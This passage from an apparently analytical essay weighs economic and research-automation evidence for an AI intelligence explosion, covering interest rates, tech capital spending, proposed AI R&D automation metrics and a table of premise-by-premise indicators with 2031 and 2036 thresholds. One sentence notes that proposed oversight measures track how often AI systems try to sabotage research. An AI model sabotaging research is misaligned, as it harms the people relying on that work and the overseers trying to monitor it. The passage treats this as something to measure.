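Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years, which could push rates up by absorbing savings. The columnist also mentions the oil shock from the war in Iran. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a Federal Reserve governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were lowering the economy's natural interest rate.

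Company spending provides another market test. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025. Forecasters expected that figure to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending. In the paper's model, this level of investment makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending shows how confident a few companies are, and they could be wrong.

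The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker now rates ten-year real interest rates as mild evidence of transformation, up from neutral in an earlier edition. A rise in these rates may be nearly as likely if the claim is false as if it's true, so by the reasoning in the Bayesian example it should count as very weak evidence.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI companies could run much more direct tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, some of which are mainly about oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. These are the most relevant to the claim:

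| Measure | Sign of growing automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | AI matches human experts | The tasks are tidier than real research |
| Trials that compare people, AI, and people working with AI | AI does best alone | Trials are expensive, and the results depend on which people take part |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | It falls faster each year | It could fall faster for other reasons |
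| Researchers' estimates of their own productivity | They rise | People judge their own productivity badly |
| How researchers spend their time | They write less code and check more of AI's work | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Number of researchers | It falls | A company may cut staff for other reasons |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | It rises | Bigger training runs also raise it |

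No single measure is reliable, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the measures together. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these figures, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed thresholds at which the figures would trigger limits. Testing the claim also requires thresholds set in advance, because without them almost any rise can look like confirmation.

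Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the numbers that would show whether the software loop sustains itself. The biggest gaps in the data concern how fast software efficiency grows inside the companies, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They would also like companies to randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, which would show how well one can replace the other. Since that would be expensive, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

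The spending figures could be especially useful because, if a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers is a good guide to how much they contribute. Older data suggest that raising AI's score on the capability index by one point helps about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of it. If running AI researchers takes half of the research budget, one extra point would add about 7 to 15 percent to research effort. The loop needs about 15 percent, so even on the most favourable estimate the share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share.

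Companies may not volunteer such sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them, because current reporting rules either don't properly cover the AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what to report.

### An indicator for each premise

The thresholds in the table below are proposals, and anyone who thinks they are too strict or too lenient should change them before the results come in. Many are conditional. For example, slow construction counts against the mechanism only once AI and robots are good enough to speed it up.

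| Premise | Indicator | Latest value | Proposed test for the end of 2031 | Proposed test for the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI work on AI software can sustain acceleration | Rise in research productivity from each extra point on the capability index | About 9%, when the loop needs 15% | **Supports:** above 15% for two generations of models in a row. **Weakens:** below 15% two years after AI takes over nearly all the research | **Supports:** each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, with staff and chips constant. **Weakens:** efficiency grows no more than threefold a year despite full automation |
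| 2. Adding chips strengthens the loop | Time it takes for the computing power a dollar buys to double | About two years | **Supports:** under 18 months. **Weakens:** two years or more, although AI does most chip design | **Supports:** under a year and still falling. **Weakens:** two years or more, although AI does most chip design |
| 3. Machines can build machines without human labour | Share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital, across the whole supply chain | Flat or falling slightly | **Supports:** it rises three years in a row, and a robot factory runs for a year without production workers. **Weakens:** it stays flat, although robots on sale can do most factory jobs | **Supports:** above 90%. **Weakens:** still close to its 2026 level |
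| 4. The loops turn fast enough | Typical time to build a chip factory in Taiwan | About 19 months | **Supports:** under 12 months. **Weakens:** 19 months or more, although robots can do most construction work | **Supports:** under 6 months. **Weakens:** more than 12 months, although robots can do most construction work |
| 5. No weak link caps the whole | Yearly growth in American electricity output | Less than 3% | **Supports:** above 8%. **Weakens:** below 4%, although robots can do most factory and construction work | **Supports:** above 19%, enough to double output in four years. **Weakens:** below 5%, although robots can do most factory and construction work |
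| 6. One combined organisation outpaces many | Lead in AI models of a company with its own leading chip factory over its closest specialised rival | No such company yet, and SpaceX's Grok trails its rivals | **Supports:** a lead of six months or more. **Weakens:** no lead, although the company makes most of its own chips | **Supports:** one such company owns more than half of the world's AI computing power. **Weakens:** specialised companies still make the leading models |
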